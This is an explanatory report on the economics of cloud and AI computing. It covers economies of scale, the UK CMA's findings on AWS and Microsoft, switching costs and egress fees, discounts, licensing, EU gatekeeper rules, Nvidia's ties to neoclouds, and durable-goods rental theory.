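Companies' own sites had 56% of data-centre capacity in 2018, and Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* forecasts that they will have 19% in 2031, but their capacity isn't shrinking. Synergy expects hyperscale capacity to more than triple and reach 67% of the total. If hyperscale capacity exactly triples, companies' own sites will have about 28% more capacity in 2031 than they have now. CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* quotes Synergy's chief analyst,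 John Dinsdale, as saying that AI servers are helping these sites grow.

### How big does a provider need to be?

The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a firm's average cost is about as low as it can get. If that size is close to the size of the whole market, one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two could, and the industry is a natural monopoly. If it is 1% of the market, dozens of firms can operate efficiently.

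A simple cost formula shows what determines it:

Average cost = running cost per unit + fixed cost ÷ number of units

Suppose a provider that only rents out GPUs spends $2.00 per GPU-hour on hardware, power and space, plus $200 million a year on software, security and sales, however many GPUs it runs. For the fixed cost to add no more than 5%, or 10 cents per GPU-hour, the provider must sell 2 billion GPU-hours a year, or keep about 228,000 GPUs rented around the clock. If it offers a full range of cloud services and its fixed cost is $2 billion a year, it needs about 2.3 million GPUs.

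Google's 25% share is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, so the world total is about 20 million. If providers rented out all of it, there would be room for nearly 90 efficient GPU specialists but only about nine efficient full-range clouds. The fixed costs are illustrative, but a provider's range of services clearly has a large effect on how many efficient providers the market has room for. Cloud spending has also doubled in eight quarters, which makes room for twice as many firms of a given size unless fixed costs rise as well.

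### Where does size save money?

Many of the best-known savings from scale come from buildings and power. *The Cost of a Cloud* (Greenberg, Hamilton and colleagues, 2009) attributed about 45% of a large data centre's cost to servers, 25% to power and cooling equipment, 15% to electricity and 15% to networking. Savings on buildings and power matter less for AI because, by Patel and Nishball's figures, hosting is only about a fifth of a GPU server's cost.

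The table compares a hyperscaler that has 2 million GPUs with a mid-sized provider that has 100,000. Both run the eight-GPU example server at its original price of $400,000. The differences between them are assumed, except for the staffing ratios, which Armbrust and colleagues reported for 2006.

| Source of saving | Assumed difference | Hyperscaler's saving per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other fixed costs | $200 million a year for each | 22 cents |
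| Finance | Cost of capital of 10% instead of 14% | 16 cents |
| Bulk buying | Servers 10% cheaper | 14 cents |
| Staff | 1,000 servers per administrator instead of 140 | 2 cents |
| Efficient buildings | 14% less electricity per server | 2 cents |

Together these savings come to roughly 55 cents, or about a quarter of the example's $2.29 cost. Very little of the savings comes from running the machines more efficiently.

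**Buildings and power.** A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computers. *The Datacenter as a Computer* (Barroso and Hölzle, 2009), by two Google engineers, cited an estimate that 85% of data centres had a PUE above 3, meaning that cooling and other overheads used more than twice as much power as the computers. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 for 2024, compared with 1.56 in the Uptime Institute's survey. For a server that draws 10 kilowatts, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that difference adds about 5 cents to the cost of a GPU-hour. A mid-sized provider with a modern building and a PUE of 1.25 would pay less than 2 cents more per GPU-hour than Google.

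PUE can't fall below 1, so however large Google becomes, it can save at most another 8% of its electricity this way. Companies can also rent efficient buildings. According to CIO Dive, hyperscalers lease the buildings that hold about 40% of their capacity. They also spread their servers over many sites. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* counted 1,297 large data centres in late 2025. If costs kept falling as a site grew, these firms would presumably have built fewer, larger sites.

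Cheap electricity is harder for smaller companies to match, because a company that can contract for a gigawatt may get a better price or an earlier grid connection. But a very large operator can also run out of good sites, as Azure has in Ireland.

**Bulk buying.** Large buyers' discounts are mostly secret, but the price increases of 2026 give a rough idea of the gap. If a hyperscaler and a small company had paid the same before, and the hyperscaler's price then rose by 15% and the small company's by 45%, the hyperscaler would now pay 21% less. A large neocloud probably pays a price closer to the hyperscaler's. The supply agreements described earlier also make the biggest buyers more certain that their hardware will arrive.

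Bulk discounts may keep growing even at hyperscaler size because, unlike the savings from efficient cooling, they come from bargaining power. A buyer that takes a tenth of a chip maker's output can threaten to buy elsewhere. The discount it wins moves profit from the chip maker to the cloud provider, but the chip costs just as much to make. Bulk buying can therefore make an industry more concentrated without making computing cheaper to produce.

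**Finance.** Comparing interest rates overstates the hyperscalers' advantage. A company that borrows at 5% to buy GPUs still takes the risk that rents will fall, and its shareholders want to be paid for that risk. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) estimated in *Appendix E* that AWS and Microsoft's cloud business needed a return of 10–14% a year before tax to satisfy investors. That range includes the 13% at which Patel and Nishball's mediocre data-centre operator borrowed.

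Still, a company with large profits from advertising, shopping or office software can invest for years without a bank loan. This advantage comes from the parent company's wealth, so a rich firm with no servers would have it too. Companies without a rich parent can also raise money if they have enough customers. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power for leading AI models.

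**Custom chips.** Designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes a thousand or a million of them. If the design costs $1 billion and each chip saves $5,000 compared with buying from Nvidia, the company needs 200,000 chips to break even. At 2 million chips, it saves $4,500 per chip after design costs, so the advantage keeps growing at scales well beyond those of most neoclouds.

This helps to explain Google's lead in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's AI computing power comes from its own chips, called TPUs. But the other hyperscalers still relied mainly on Nvidia at the end of 2025, so custom chips can't explain most of what they owned. Companies can also buy custom chips that someone else designed. For example, Epoch reported that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026.

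**Software and range.** Once a provider has written a database service, it can offer it to another customer at little extra cost. In the example, growing from 100,000 GPUs to 500,000 saves 18 cents per GPU-hour, while growing from 500,000 to 2 million saves only another 3 cents. The savings last longer for a provider that keeps adding services, because each has its own development cost to spread across customers. A wide range of services also attracts customers who want servers, databases, security and data analysis from the same firm. This is probably the main reason so few companies compete with AWS across its whole business.

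Pooling many customers' demand saves money too, but as the earlier calculation showed, most of that gain comes with the first few hundred customers.

### What did the UK regulator find?

The CMA's *Summary of final decision* (July 2025) concluded that competition in cloud services was not working well. In the market for infrastructure services across the UK and the European Economic Area, AWS and Microsoft each had a 30–40% share, and Google had 5–10%. The CMA found that larger providers had lower average costs and that customers cared about the range of services. It also found that a new provider had to invest heavily in data centres, networks and servers, and would lose much of that money if it failed.

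The two market leaders had described their industry in almost opposite ways. Microsoft told the CMA that economies of scale meant that "only a relatively limited number of players will compete" in infrastructure. CRA's *Economic response*, a submission by AWS's consultants, argued that entry costs were moderate and that economies of scale were limited for larger providers. Each argument suited the company behind it, because Microsoft's makes having few competitors seem natural and AWS's suggests that new competitors can keep the leaders in check.

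The CMA also compared each company's profit with the capital in its cloud business. The table gives two of the resulting measures for AWS. One counts all of AWS's assets as capital, which the CMA thinks understates the return.

| Year | Return after subtracting estimated short-term debts | Return on all assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 37% | 28% |
| 2021 | 37% | 29% |
| 2022 | 32% | 26% |
| 2023 | 28% | 23% |
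| 2024 | 30% | 26% |

Every figure is well above the 10–14% that investors required. Azure's return had also been above 20% for three years.

These returns imply that AWS's prices were well above its costs. In 2024 its operating profit was 37% of revenue. With a 30% return, AWS had about $1.23 of capital for every dollar of revenue, so a 14% return would have required only 17 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. If its costs and sales had stayed the same, AWS could therefore have charged about 20% less and still satisfied its investors, or 17% less on the stricter measure.

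The true gap is probably smaller. AWS's reported assets are mainly property, equipment, leases and unpaid customer bills, and largely exclude the software its engineers have written over two decades. Counting that software as capital would lower the return. AWS has also invested heavily in AI since 2024, and nobody knows yet what that will earn.

High profits are compatible with economies of scale. If AWS has lower costs than its rivals and the rivals' costs set the market price, AWS keeps the difference as profit, and customers don't get most of the savings. The CMA would expect such profits to attract competitors who gradually bring prices down, so it treats profits that persist as a sign of barriers to entry. It concluded that AWS and Microsoft both had significant market power.

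Google's history shows how expensive it can be to overcome those barriers. Google entered the market in 2008, and its cloud business lost 74 cents per dollar of revenue in 2018 and about $12 billion in total between 2020 and 2022. It first reported an annual profit in 2023, after 15 years of losses that few companies could have paid for, and by 2024 its operating margin was 14%. One would expect this pattern from a business with large fixed costs, though Google also raised its 2021 and 2022 margins by about four percentage points each by writing off servers over six years instead of four.

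The CMA's decision covers the period before most of the current AI boom. The CMA found that renting AI chips had so far had little effect on competition, because the customers were mainly a few AI developers and AI chips were no substitute for ordinary cloud services. By that reasoning, a new company could succeed in GPU rental without threatening AWS's business with banks and retailers. But Google Cloud's revenue has since doubled in a year, and AI now makes up a much larger part of the market.

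### Neoclouds as a test

The growth of new providers suggests that AI computing is not a natural monopoly, because in a natural monopoly they should have failed quickly. CoreWeave went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion of revenue a quarter in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had about 2% of the cloud market, while SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, had 3% and Anthropic had 2%.

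Neoclouds are also cheaper. The October index of completed neocloud rentals put an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while AWS's on-demand price works out at $6.88. AWS's price includes easy access to its other services and the right to stop at any time, but the gap is far too large for small differences in quality to explain. The neocloud price isn't obviously loss-making. If a neocloud's costs were the $1.525 an hour that Patel and Nishball estimated for a mediocre operator, it would break even at that price by renting out its chips 56% of the time.

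The neoclouds' success shows that a fairly small provider's costs can be well below what AWS, the largest provider, charges. It doesn't prove that neoclouds have lower costs than AWS. AWS may be able to match their prices but prefer not to, because a price cut would also apply to customers who already pay more.

Some hyperscalers are customers of neoclouds. Microsoft rents computing power from them and resells it to its own customers, and Meta has signed a deal with CoreWeave. If hyperscalers could run GPUs at a much lower cost than anyone else, they would have little reason to do this in normal times. During a shortage, though, they may need chips and power sooner than they can install their own, or want someone else to bear the risk that demand falls.

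That risk is the neoclouds' main weakness. A neocloud running the example server with Patel and Nishball's hosting bill and a 14% cost of capital would pay $1.98 per available GPU-hour. If it rented out the chips 90% of the time at $2.74, it would earn $2.47 per available hour, and a 20% fall in rents would eliminate its profit. A hyperscaler with a 10% cost of capital and a 10% discount on the server would pay $1.68 and still make money at the lower rent. This 30-cent cost advantage hardly matters while chips are scarce, but it could determine which companies survive an oversupply.

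Neoclouds' debts make a fall in rents more dangerous, because payments are due even when chips are idle. Many also rely on Nvidia for their chips and on a few large customers, as CoreWeave has relied on Microsoft. Dinsdale expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. Entry during a boom is therefore good evidence that small providers can get started, but weaker evidence that they can last.

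AI companies that build their own data centres may be stronger competitors, because they can use the chips themselves if nobody rents them. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) argues that AI laboratories are becoming hyperscalers. If this is right, AI computing could have more large owners in a few years.

### How much does scale explain?

The economist George Stigler proposed judging which firm sizes are efficient by seeing which ones gain market share over time. By his test, AWS is bigger than it needs to be. Its share fell from 29% to 26% in a year, while Google's rose from 13% to 16% and several much smaller providers entered the top ten. A chip shortage distorts the test, because customers go to whichever provider has chips. Even so, a provider with 16% of the market, and perhaps much less, seems able to compete with one with 26%.

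Economies of scale explain well why a company with ten servers has higher costs than a cloud provider, and why few firms can offer everything AWS does. They also explain part of Google's lead in AI chips. They don't explain why three companies have 61% of the market if there is room for about nine full-range clouds, or why much smaller firms can rent out the same Nvidia chips for less than half AWS's on-demand price.

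The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, gave the CMA a more favourable view of concentration. It cited research by Ganapati on US industries outside manufacturing between 1972 and 2012, which found that concentration tended to rise along with productivity and output while prices stayed low. Cloud computing's output has also grown enormously, but the evidence on its prices is less clear. The CMA found that some had risen and others had fallen, and AWS's returns suggest that it kept a good part of its savings.

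Lower costs should also matter less when customers can't easily switch providers. The CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers switch each year, so a provider can keep a large market share long after rivals have matched its costs.

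## Which business practices strengthen the largest providers?

Companies may stay with a cloud provider because it serves them well or because leaving would be too expensive or difficult. Providers can make leaving harder through their fees, technology, discounts and the price of software that customers also need elsewhere. One test of such a practice is whether the provider would still want it if every customer could leave easily and for free.

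### What a move costs

Providers charge egress fees by the gigabyte, while bringing data in usually costs nothing, although it uses the same network.

In January 2024, Google dropped its fee for customers who leave completely, according to HFS Research. Amazon did the same in March, shortly after the EU's Data Act, which regulates switching between providers, came into force, according to Voss in *The Architecture You Did Not Design*. These waivers cost the providers little because few customers leave.

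The egress fee matters more to a company that wants to use two clouds at once. Suppose it keeps its data at AWS but wants to run AI work at a neocloud. Renting eight H100s there around the clock, at the October price of $2.74 an hour per chip, would save it about $24,000 a month compared with AWS's on-demand price. If the work needs 200 terabytes of new data a month and the fee is 5 cents a gigabyte, the company pays AWS $10,000 a month to move the data, which is about two fifths of the saving. The fee therefore protects AWS's GPU prices from competition, as well as its storage business.

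Rewriting software often costs far more than moving data. A virtual server runs much the same programs on any cloud, but each provider also sells services that nobody else offers, such as Amazon's DynamoDB database. Programmers have to change the code of a program written for DynamoDB before it can use a rival's database, and they also have to rebuild the rules that decide who may open which data.

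Using such a service can still make sense. If DynamoDB saves a company half an engineer's time, worth $100,000 a year, but adds $300,000 to the cost of a later move, a company that leaves after three years breaks even. If customers could leave freely, a provider would still want to build a good database but would have less reason to make it hard to connect to other clouds, so this practice partly passes the test.

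Suppose a company spends $2 million a year with one provider and could get the same service from another for $1.6 million. It stores a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data. Six engineers, who cost $200,000 a year each, need six months to adapt the company's software. For three months the company pays both providers while it checks that the new system works.

| Cost of moving | Amount |
|---|---|
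| Data transfer at 5 cents a gigabyte | $50,000 |
| Rewriting software | $600,000 |
| Three months of double running | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,050,000 |

A saving of $400,000 a year recovers the cost of the move in about 32 months. At an 8% cost of capital, five years of savings are worth about $1.6 million, so a company that plans that far ahead should move. Three years of savings are worth only $1.03 million, slightly less than the move costs.

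| Change to the example | Cost of moving | Months to pay off |
|---|---|---|
| No egress fee | $1,000,000 | 30 |
| Half as much rewriting | $750,000 | 23 |
| 20 petabytes of data | $2,000,000 | 60 |
| $500,000 charge for ending a contract early | $1,550,000 | 47 |

Waiving the egress fee brings this company's payoff forward by less than two months. The fee is a serious obstacle only for companies that store a lot of data relative to what they spend on computing.

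The current provider can charge more because of these switching costs. A cost of $1.05 million, spread over five years at 8%, is about $263,000 a year. The provider could therefore charge about 16% more than its rival before the customer would save money by leaving.

AI may weaken this advantage, since rewriting is the largest cost in the example. In *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching at least somewhat. But Microsoft's migration agent, released in November 2025, mainly moves work from companies' own servers into the cloud. If agents remain better at this than at moving work between clouds, they will bring in new customers faster than they help existing ones leave.

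### How stuck are customers?

In a survey of businesses in the Netherlands, the UK, the US and Germany, published in November, only 11% said they could move their critical work away from their largest provider within three weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Nine-in-ten businesses can't ditch their cloud provider*). Another 55% said it would take more than three months or wasn't currently possible.

The sponsor, Leaseweb, is a hosting company that competes with the hyperscalers. Three weeks is also a demanding deadline. 37signals took six months to move seven applications, even with an experienced team. The same answers imply that about 45% of the businesses could leave within three months. Those businesses can credibly threaten to leave when their contracts come up for renewal.

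Other surveys give gloomier results. *Cloud Cutoff Would Paralyze 97% of IT Teams, Study Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports research by the analyst firm Futurum in which only 2.9% of companies could move critical work to another provider within 30 days. More companies should be able to move within 30 days than within three weeks, so the gap between 2.9% and 11% must come from differences in the questions or respondents. *Lock-in is not theoretical*, a survey by the smaller cloud provider Civo, found that only one in four UK leaders believed they could leave a major US provider. Both Civo and Red Hat, the software company behind the Futurum study, benefit if companies worry about being stuck.

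The providers reply that customers can use several clouds, but the CMA found that this was rare, particularly among smaller firms, according to TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft*. The providers also say that prices were falling before 2026, and AWS cut some GPU prices by up to 45% in 2025. But hardware had been getting cheaper for decades, so falling prices don't show that customers received all of the savings, and AWS's high returns suggest they didn't.

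In a survey by HFS Research, 26% of respondents had ended a multi-year contract with their main hyperscaler in the previous 12 months, but the CMA found that less than 1% of customers switch each year. Both figures can be roughly right if most companies that end a contract then sign a new one with the same provider on better terms.

Growth gives the providers a better defence. Cloud spending has doubled in two years. If a customer's use grows that fast, half of its work at the end of that period is new, and it can give that half to another provider without moving anything. This helps to explain how Google gained market share while hardly anyone switched. But new programs often need old data, so a fee for sending data between clouds can hold back competition for new work even when providers don't charge customers to leave.

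### Discounts and free credits

Large customers can get a discount on everything they buy if they commit to a minimum spend. Suppose a company uses services with a list price of $10 million a year and gets 10% off for committing to that sum, so it pays $9 million. A rival wants to take over $2 million of the work, but the rest is too hard to move.

If the company gives the rival that work at renewal, it pays its old provider $8 million and loses the discount. The rival therefore has to charge less than $1 million, half the list price, to beat a 10% discount. Discounts usually come in steps, which softens the effect. If spending $8 million still earned 7% off, the rival would have to charge less than $1.56 million, a discount of 22%.

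A rival is in a worse position during the contract, because the company owes the full commitment anyway. Moving work to the rival saves the company nothing unless its other use of the current provider grows enough to fill the gap. The Negotiation Experts, a consultancy, advise customers to negotiate a right to leave on each anniversary of the contract for 25–50% of the remaining commitment. A company with $2 million left to spend would then pay at least $500,000 to leave, as in the last row of the table above.

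Providers can defend such discounts as ordinary competition, and some of the discounts reflect lower costs. A customer who reserves particular servers for three years helps the provider decide what hardware to buy and reduces the risk that it will stand idle. A promise to spend $10 million on anything is much less useful for planning, so a discount for it is harder to justify by cost. The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* lists certain discounts among the issues under investigation, but the CMA leaves them out of its summary of the problems it found.

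The hyperscalers also give start-ups free credits, in some cases worth more than $100,000. At AWS's 2024 operating margin of 37%, a $100,000 credit would cost AWS about $63,000, or less if the start-up uses servers that would otherwise be idle.

Suppose AWS gives such credits to ten start-ups, nine fail, and the tenth goes on to spend $500,000 a year. AWS spends $630,000 on credits and makes a profit of $185,000 a year from the survivor, so it needs that customer to stay for almost three and a half years to recover that amount. Free credits are a good deal for start-ups, most of which never have to pay for them. If customers could leave freely, a provider would still offer some credits, but probably much less. Smaller hosts with thin margins can't easily match the offer, however good their service is.

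A start-up can limit the later cost by spending its credits on ordinary virtual servers and open-source databases, but that takes more work at the time when it has the fewest engineers.

### Microsoft's software on other clouds

Many companies run programs that need Microsoft's Windows Server or its database, SQL Server. They can run these programs on AWS or Google's cloud, but the provider then has to buy the licences from Microsoft, its competitor. The CMA found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much more for some of this software than it charges its own customers on Azure.

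As an example with invented prices, suppose a virtual server costs $100 a month on either cloud, and the licence costs $50 on Azure and $120 on AWS.

| | Azure | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Server | $100 | $100 |
| Microsoft licence | $50 | $120 |
| Customer pays | $150 | $220 |

To match Azure's total, AWS would have to rent out the server for $30. It would lose the customer even if its hardware cost half as much to run as Microsoft's. The licence terms don't affect a customer who uses the operating system Linux, which is free.

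Charging more for Windows on rivals' servers is the hardest of these practices to justify by cost, because an extra copy costs Microsoft almost nothing wherever it runs. Microsoft can argue that it paid to develop the software and needn't supply rivals on the same terms as itself. That explains why it charges for Windows, but not why the charge should depend so heavily on whose server the customer rents.

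The total cost to customers is uncertain. Adshead (2026), in *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*, cites an Open Cloud Coalition estimate of £60 million a year for the UK public sector. The coalition's members include Google, which loses business because of Microsoft's licences.

### What regulators have done

In its July 2025 decision, the CMA found that egress fees, Microsoft's licensing and technical barriers between clouds limit customers' choice. *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA impose rules on how a company treats customers and rivals.

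In March 2026 the CMA's Board decided not to prioritise those investigations, against the advice of its own inquiry group, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out. Both companies had instead offered changes for UK customers. The main ones are in the CMA paper:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Fee for leaving | None for at least 180 days, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS, even if the customer moves only one service |
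| Fee for using two clouds | No more than the cost of moving the data |
| Connecting clouds | Direct links between the data centres of AWS, Microsoft and Google, with a free tier at AWS |
| Missing technical information | A clear process for customers and rivals to ask for it |

The longer deadline may help more than the waiver, because a complicated move can easily take more than 90 days. If the second change, which limits the fee to cost, lowers the fee, that also suggests part of the old price was profit.

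Tech Policy Press calls the commitments non-binding, and the CMA can't fine either company for breaking them, as it could under a formal order. The egress terms protect customers more firmly because both companies agreed to write them into UK contracts. Kip Meek, who chaired the inquiry, told The Stack that the decision was "perfectly sensible and pragmatic". The CMA said that the effect on customers' choice was not yet clear, and that managing programs across several clouds was still too difficult.

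Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so the CMA opened an investigation into all its business software, including Windows and Office. In October the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in this area. A final decision is due in 2027, and the CMA may then act on cloud licensing, among other subjects, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Any change to the licence terms would need a separate legal process after that. AWS and Google customers will probably pay the higher prices for at least two years after the CMA first objected to them.

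On 8 December 2026 the European Commission named AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on very large digital platforms. They are the first cloud services to fall under the law, which normally applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. According to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026), cloud providers had avoided designation because they mostly sell to companies, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission can also designate a service after an investigation, and it had opened one into each company in November 2025.

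The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives reasons for the designation, including the two firms' leading positions over nearly two decades and proprietary technology that makes switching difficult. The companies have six months to comply, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover.

Gatekeepers must let users take their data elsewhere continuously and in real time, and must not restrict switching between software services on their platforms. Kirkwood notes that few of the other rules suit cloud computing. The Commission is still investigating whether the law can deal with cloud services effectively. Continuous access to data would help a company that wants to use two clouds, but the company would still have to rewrite any program that depends on DynamoDB before running it on another provider's cloud.

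Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft complained that the Commission had ignored Google Cloud's growing power, according to Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. Microsoft is right that Google is growing, since Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, but in the CMA's 2025 findings Google was still far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft.

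The EU's Data Act deals with fees more directly and applies to smaller providers too. From January 2027 it bans charges for switching, including egress fees. The ban and the gatekeeper decision cover different parts of a move, according to GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026). The hyperscalers had already stopped charging customers who leave, so the ban mainly prevents them from bringing those charges back. Providers may still charge for regular transfers between clouds, up to what the transfers cost them. The Act also doesn't count penalties for ending a contract early as switching charges, so the commitments described above can still keep customers from leaving.

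The US has no comparable federal law for large digital platforms, so its authorities would have to rely on ordinary competition cases, which can take years. According to press reports since late 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, has been investigating Microsoft broadly, including its cloud licensing. The CMA notes that authorities in Brazil and Japan are also examining Microsoft's conduct in cloud computing.

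### Investments that return as cloud revenue

Cloud companies have also invested billions of dollars in AI laboratories that agree to spend heavily on their clouds. In November 2025 Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which would run on Nvidia's chips.

Critics call such deals circular because the investor's money comes back as revenue. In this case, Microsoft's investment would cover at most a sixth of the $30 billion, and both investments together at most half. Anthropic has to get the rest from its customers or other investors.

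The investment works partly like an advance discount that the laboratory pays for with shares. If Microsoft made an operating profit of 30% on the Azure contract, it would earn $9 billion, more than it invested, and would also own the shares. A smaller cloud provider might offer cheaper computing and still lose the contract because it doesn't have $5 billion to invest.

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend a large share of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder to switch cloud providers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about AI developers whose products compete with theirs, but they didn't conclude that anyone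 had broken the law.

Providers have a real cost reason to seek long commitments from AI laboratories. A provider pays for data centres up to two years before it can bill anyone, and few other customers could use that much capacity if a laboratory withdrew. Requiring a laboratory to use only one cloud would be much harder to defend, and the largest laboratories have mostly avoided such terms. Anthropic has large contracts with both Amazon and Google, and OpenAI, which once depended on Azure, signed a $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025. These deals commit a lot of spending, but the laboratories can still make the hyperscalers compete for their business, and smaller cloud providers are more likely to lose out.

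### Nvidia and the neoclouds

Nvidia has an interest in helping the hyperscalers' smaller competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design AI chips that could replace Nvidia's, while a neocloud such as CoreWeave doesn't design its own. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can decide who gets its chips first, and CoreWeave has several times been among the first to offer a new Nvidia chip. This doesn't prove favouritism, because a neocloud with suitable power and cooling may be ready sooner.

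Nvidia also helps to finance neoclouds. It owns shares in CoreWeave, which disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to pay until April 2032 for capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a promise makes lenders more willing to lend, so it can reduce the hyperscalers' financing advantage, which was 16 cents per GPU-hour in the earlier example.

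The promise costs Nvidia little in normal times. Suppose it earns $200,000 of profit on the chips in one server and agrees to rent any unsold hours at $2.00 per GPU-hour. If a fifth of the hours go unsold, Nvidia pays about $28,000 a year, which would use up its profit in seven years. If half go unsold, it pays $70,000 a year, which would use up the profit in less than three. Rentals would probably fall that far when Nvidia's chip sales were falling too, so the risk is larger than it appears while chips are scarce.

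These arrangements give customers more providers to choose from, and neocloud prices are well below AWS's. But Nvidia's support makes the neoclouds' growth weaker evidence that small providers can compete on their own. Without it, some would have to pay more for loans or stop expanding. Ownership of AI chips is more widely spread than before, but many of the new owners depend on a single supplier, Nvidia, for their hardware and, in some cases, part of their financing. Among large cloud providers, only the hyperscalers can use their own chips instead if they dislike Nvidia's terms.

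## Do suppliers gain from making customers rent?

A company that makes a long-lasting machine can sometimes earn more by renting it out than by selling it, for reasons economists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s. Their theory applies to firms that dominate the supply of a machine, but most cloud providers rent out machines that other companies make. The theory therefore does not readily support some observers' suspicion that today's expensive hardware is meant to turn owners into renters.

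### Why a monopolist might refuse to sell

Coase (1972) argued in *Durability and Monopoly* that the only seller of a long-lasting product competes with its own future sales. It would like to charge a high price now to the customers who want the product most and a lower price to everyone else later. But customers who expect the lower price will wait for it, so the seller can't get the high price. If it can change its price often enough, the price falls almost to cost. A monopolist that rents out its product avoids this problem, because customers pay only for current use and gain nothing by waiting.

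Bulow (1982), in *Durable-Goods Monopolists*, put the argument into a simple model with two periods, here two years. The machine costs nothing to make and is worthless after the second year, and money next year is worth as much as money now. A year's use is worth between 0 and 1 to each customer, and these values are spread evenly. If q is the share of customers who use the machine, the rent for a year is therefore

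p = 1 − q

A maker that charges a yearly rent of p earns p × (1 − p) a year. It earns the most at a rent of 0.5, when half the customers rent. It then earns 0.25 a year, or 0.50 over two years.

A maker that sells its machines could earn the same 0.50 by charging 1 for two years' use, if customers believed it would never cut the price. They have no reason to believe this, because half of them will still have no machine in the second year, and the maker could earn a little more by offering them one for 0.25. The least keen first-year buyer, who values each year's use at 0.5, would rather wait for that price than pay more than 0.75 in the first year.

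The maker has to plan for this. If a share q₁ of customers buys in the first year, its best price in the second is (1 − q₁) ÷ 2. It can then charge at most 1.5 × (1 − q₁) in the first year, so its total profit is

1.5 × q₁ × (1 − q₁) + (1 − q₁)² ÷ 4

This is highest when q₁ is 0.4.

| | Renting | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Price in year one | 0.50 for the year | 0.90 to buy |
| Customers with a machine in year one | 50% | 40% |
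| Price in year two | 0.50 for the year | 0.30 to buy |
| Customers with a machine in year two | 50% | 70% |
| Maker's profit | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Customers' gain (value of use minus price) | 0.25 | 0.325 |

The maker earns 11% more by renting out its machines than by selling them, but customers lose more than the maker gains. By the second year, fewer customers have a machine than they would if the maker sold them.

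### When the theory doesn't apply

The most important condition is market power over the machine itself. A firm can force customers to rent only if it makes something they can't get elsewhere. If a cloud provider refuses to sell servers with Nvidia chips, for example, its customers can buy them from Dell.

The theory also assumes that customers are many and small. *Durable Good Monopoly*, which works through Bulow's model, includes a case with only two customers in which the maker earns more by selling than by renting. Suppose a year's use is worth 10 to one customer and 4 to the other. The maker earns most from renting by charging 10 a year, which only the first customer pays, for a total of 20 over two years. If it sells, it can charge the first customer 20 immediately. That customer gains nothing by waiting, because the maker has no reason to cut the price until the first customer has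 bought. The maker can then sell a machine to the second customer for 4 in the second year, for a total of 24. AI chips resemble this case more than Bulow's, since a handful of companies buy most of them.

A seller can also keep its price high if its production costs rise with output, if new customers keep arriving, or if it has a reputation for never cutting prices. Frequent new models help too, because last year's machine then competes less with this year's. Nvidia benefits from most of these, and its profit margin suggests it hardly needs to rent out its chips to keep their price high.

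*Marketing Channels and the Durable Goods Monopolist* finds that a maker that reaches customers through other firms does better when those firms sell its product than when they rent it out. Under that model, Nvidia would prefer its chips to go through Dell rather than AWS. *Leasing and Selling* adds that a monopolist should sell only if sold machines lose value much faster than leased ones. Neither model was built for AI chips, but together they show that the advantage of renting can easily disappear.

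### What happened when IBM had to sell

US courts dealt with this question before Coase explained it. United Shoe Machinery had more than 75% of the American market for shoe-making machines, and shoe manufacturers could only lease the most important ones. In 1953 a federal judge ruled that this broke competition law and ordered the company to offer its machines for sale.

IBM also mainly leased its machines. In 1956 it accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, which required it to offer its computers for sale. Most customers went on renting, according to *The Leasing Monopolist* (Wiley, Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1990). Renting made sense because computers were expensive and went out of date quickly, and a customer who rented could hand an old one back.

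The decree is therefore weak evidence that IBM had been forcing customers to rent. But an offer to sell doesn't give customers a real choice if the price is too high. United had once offered a lease without its usual restrictions, but asked for such a large initial payment that no manufacturer chose it. IBM's decree also helped customers who never bought a computer, because leasing companies in the 1960s bought IBM machines and rented them out for less than IBM charged.

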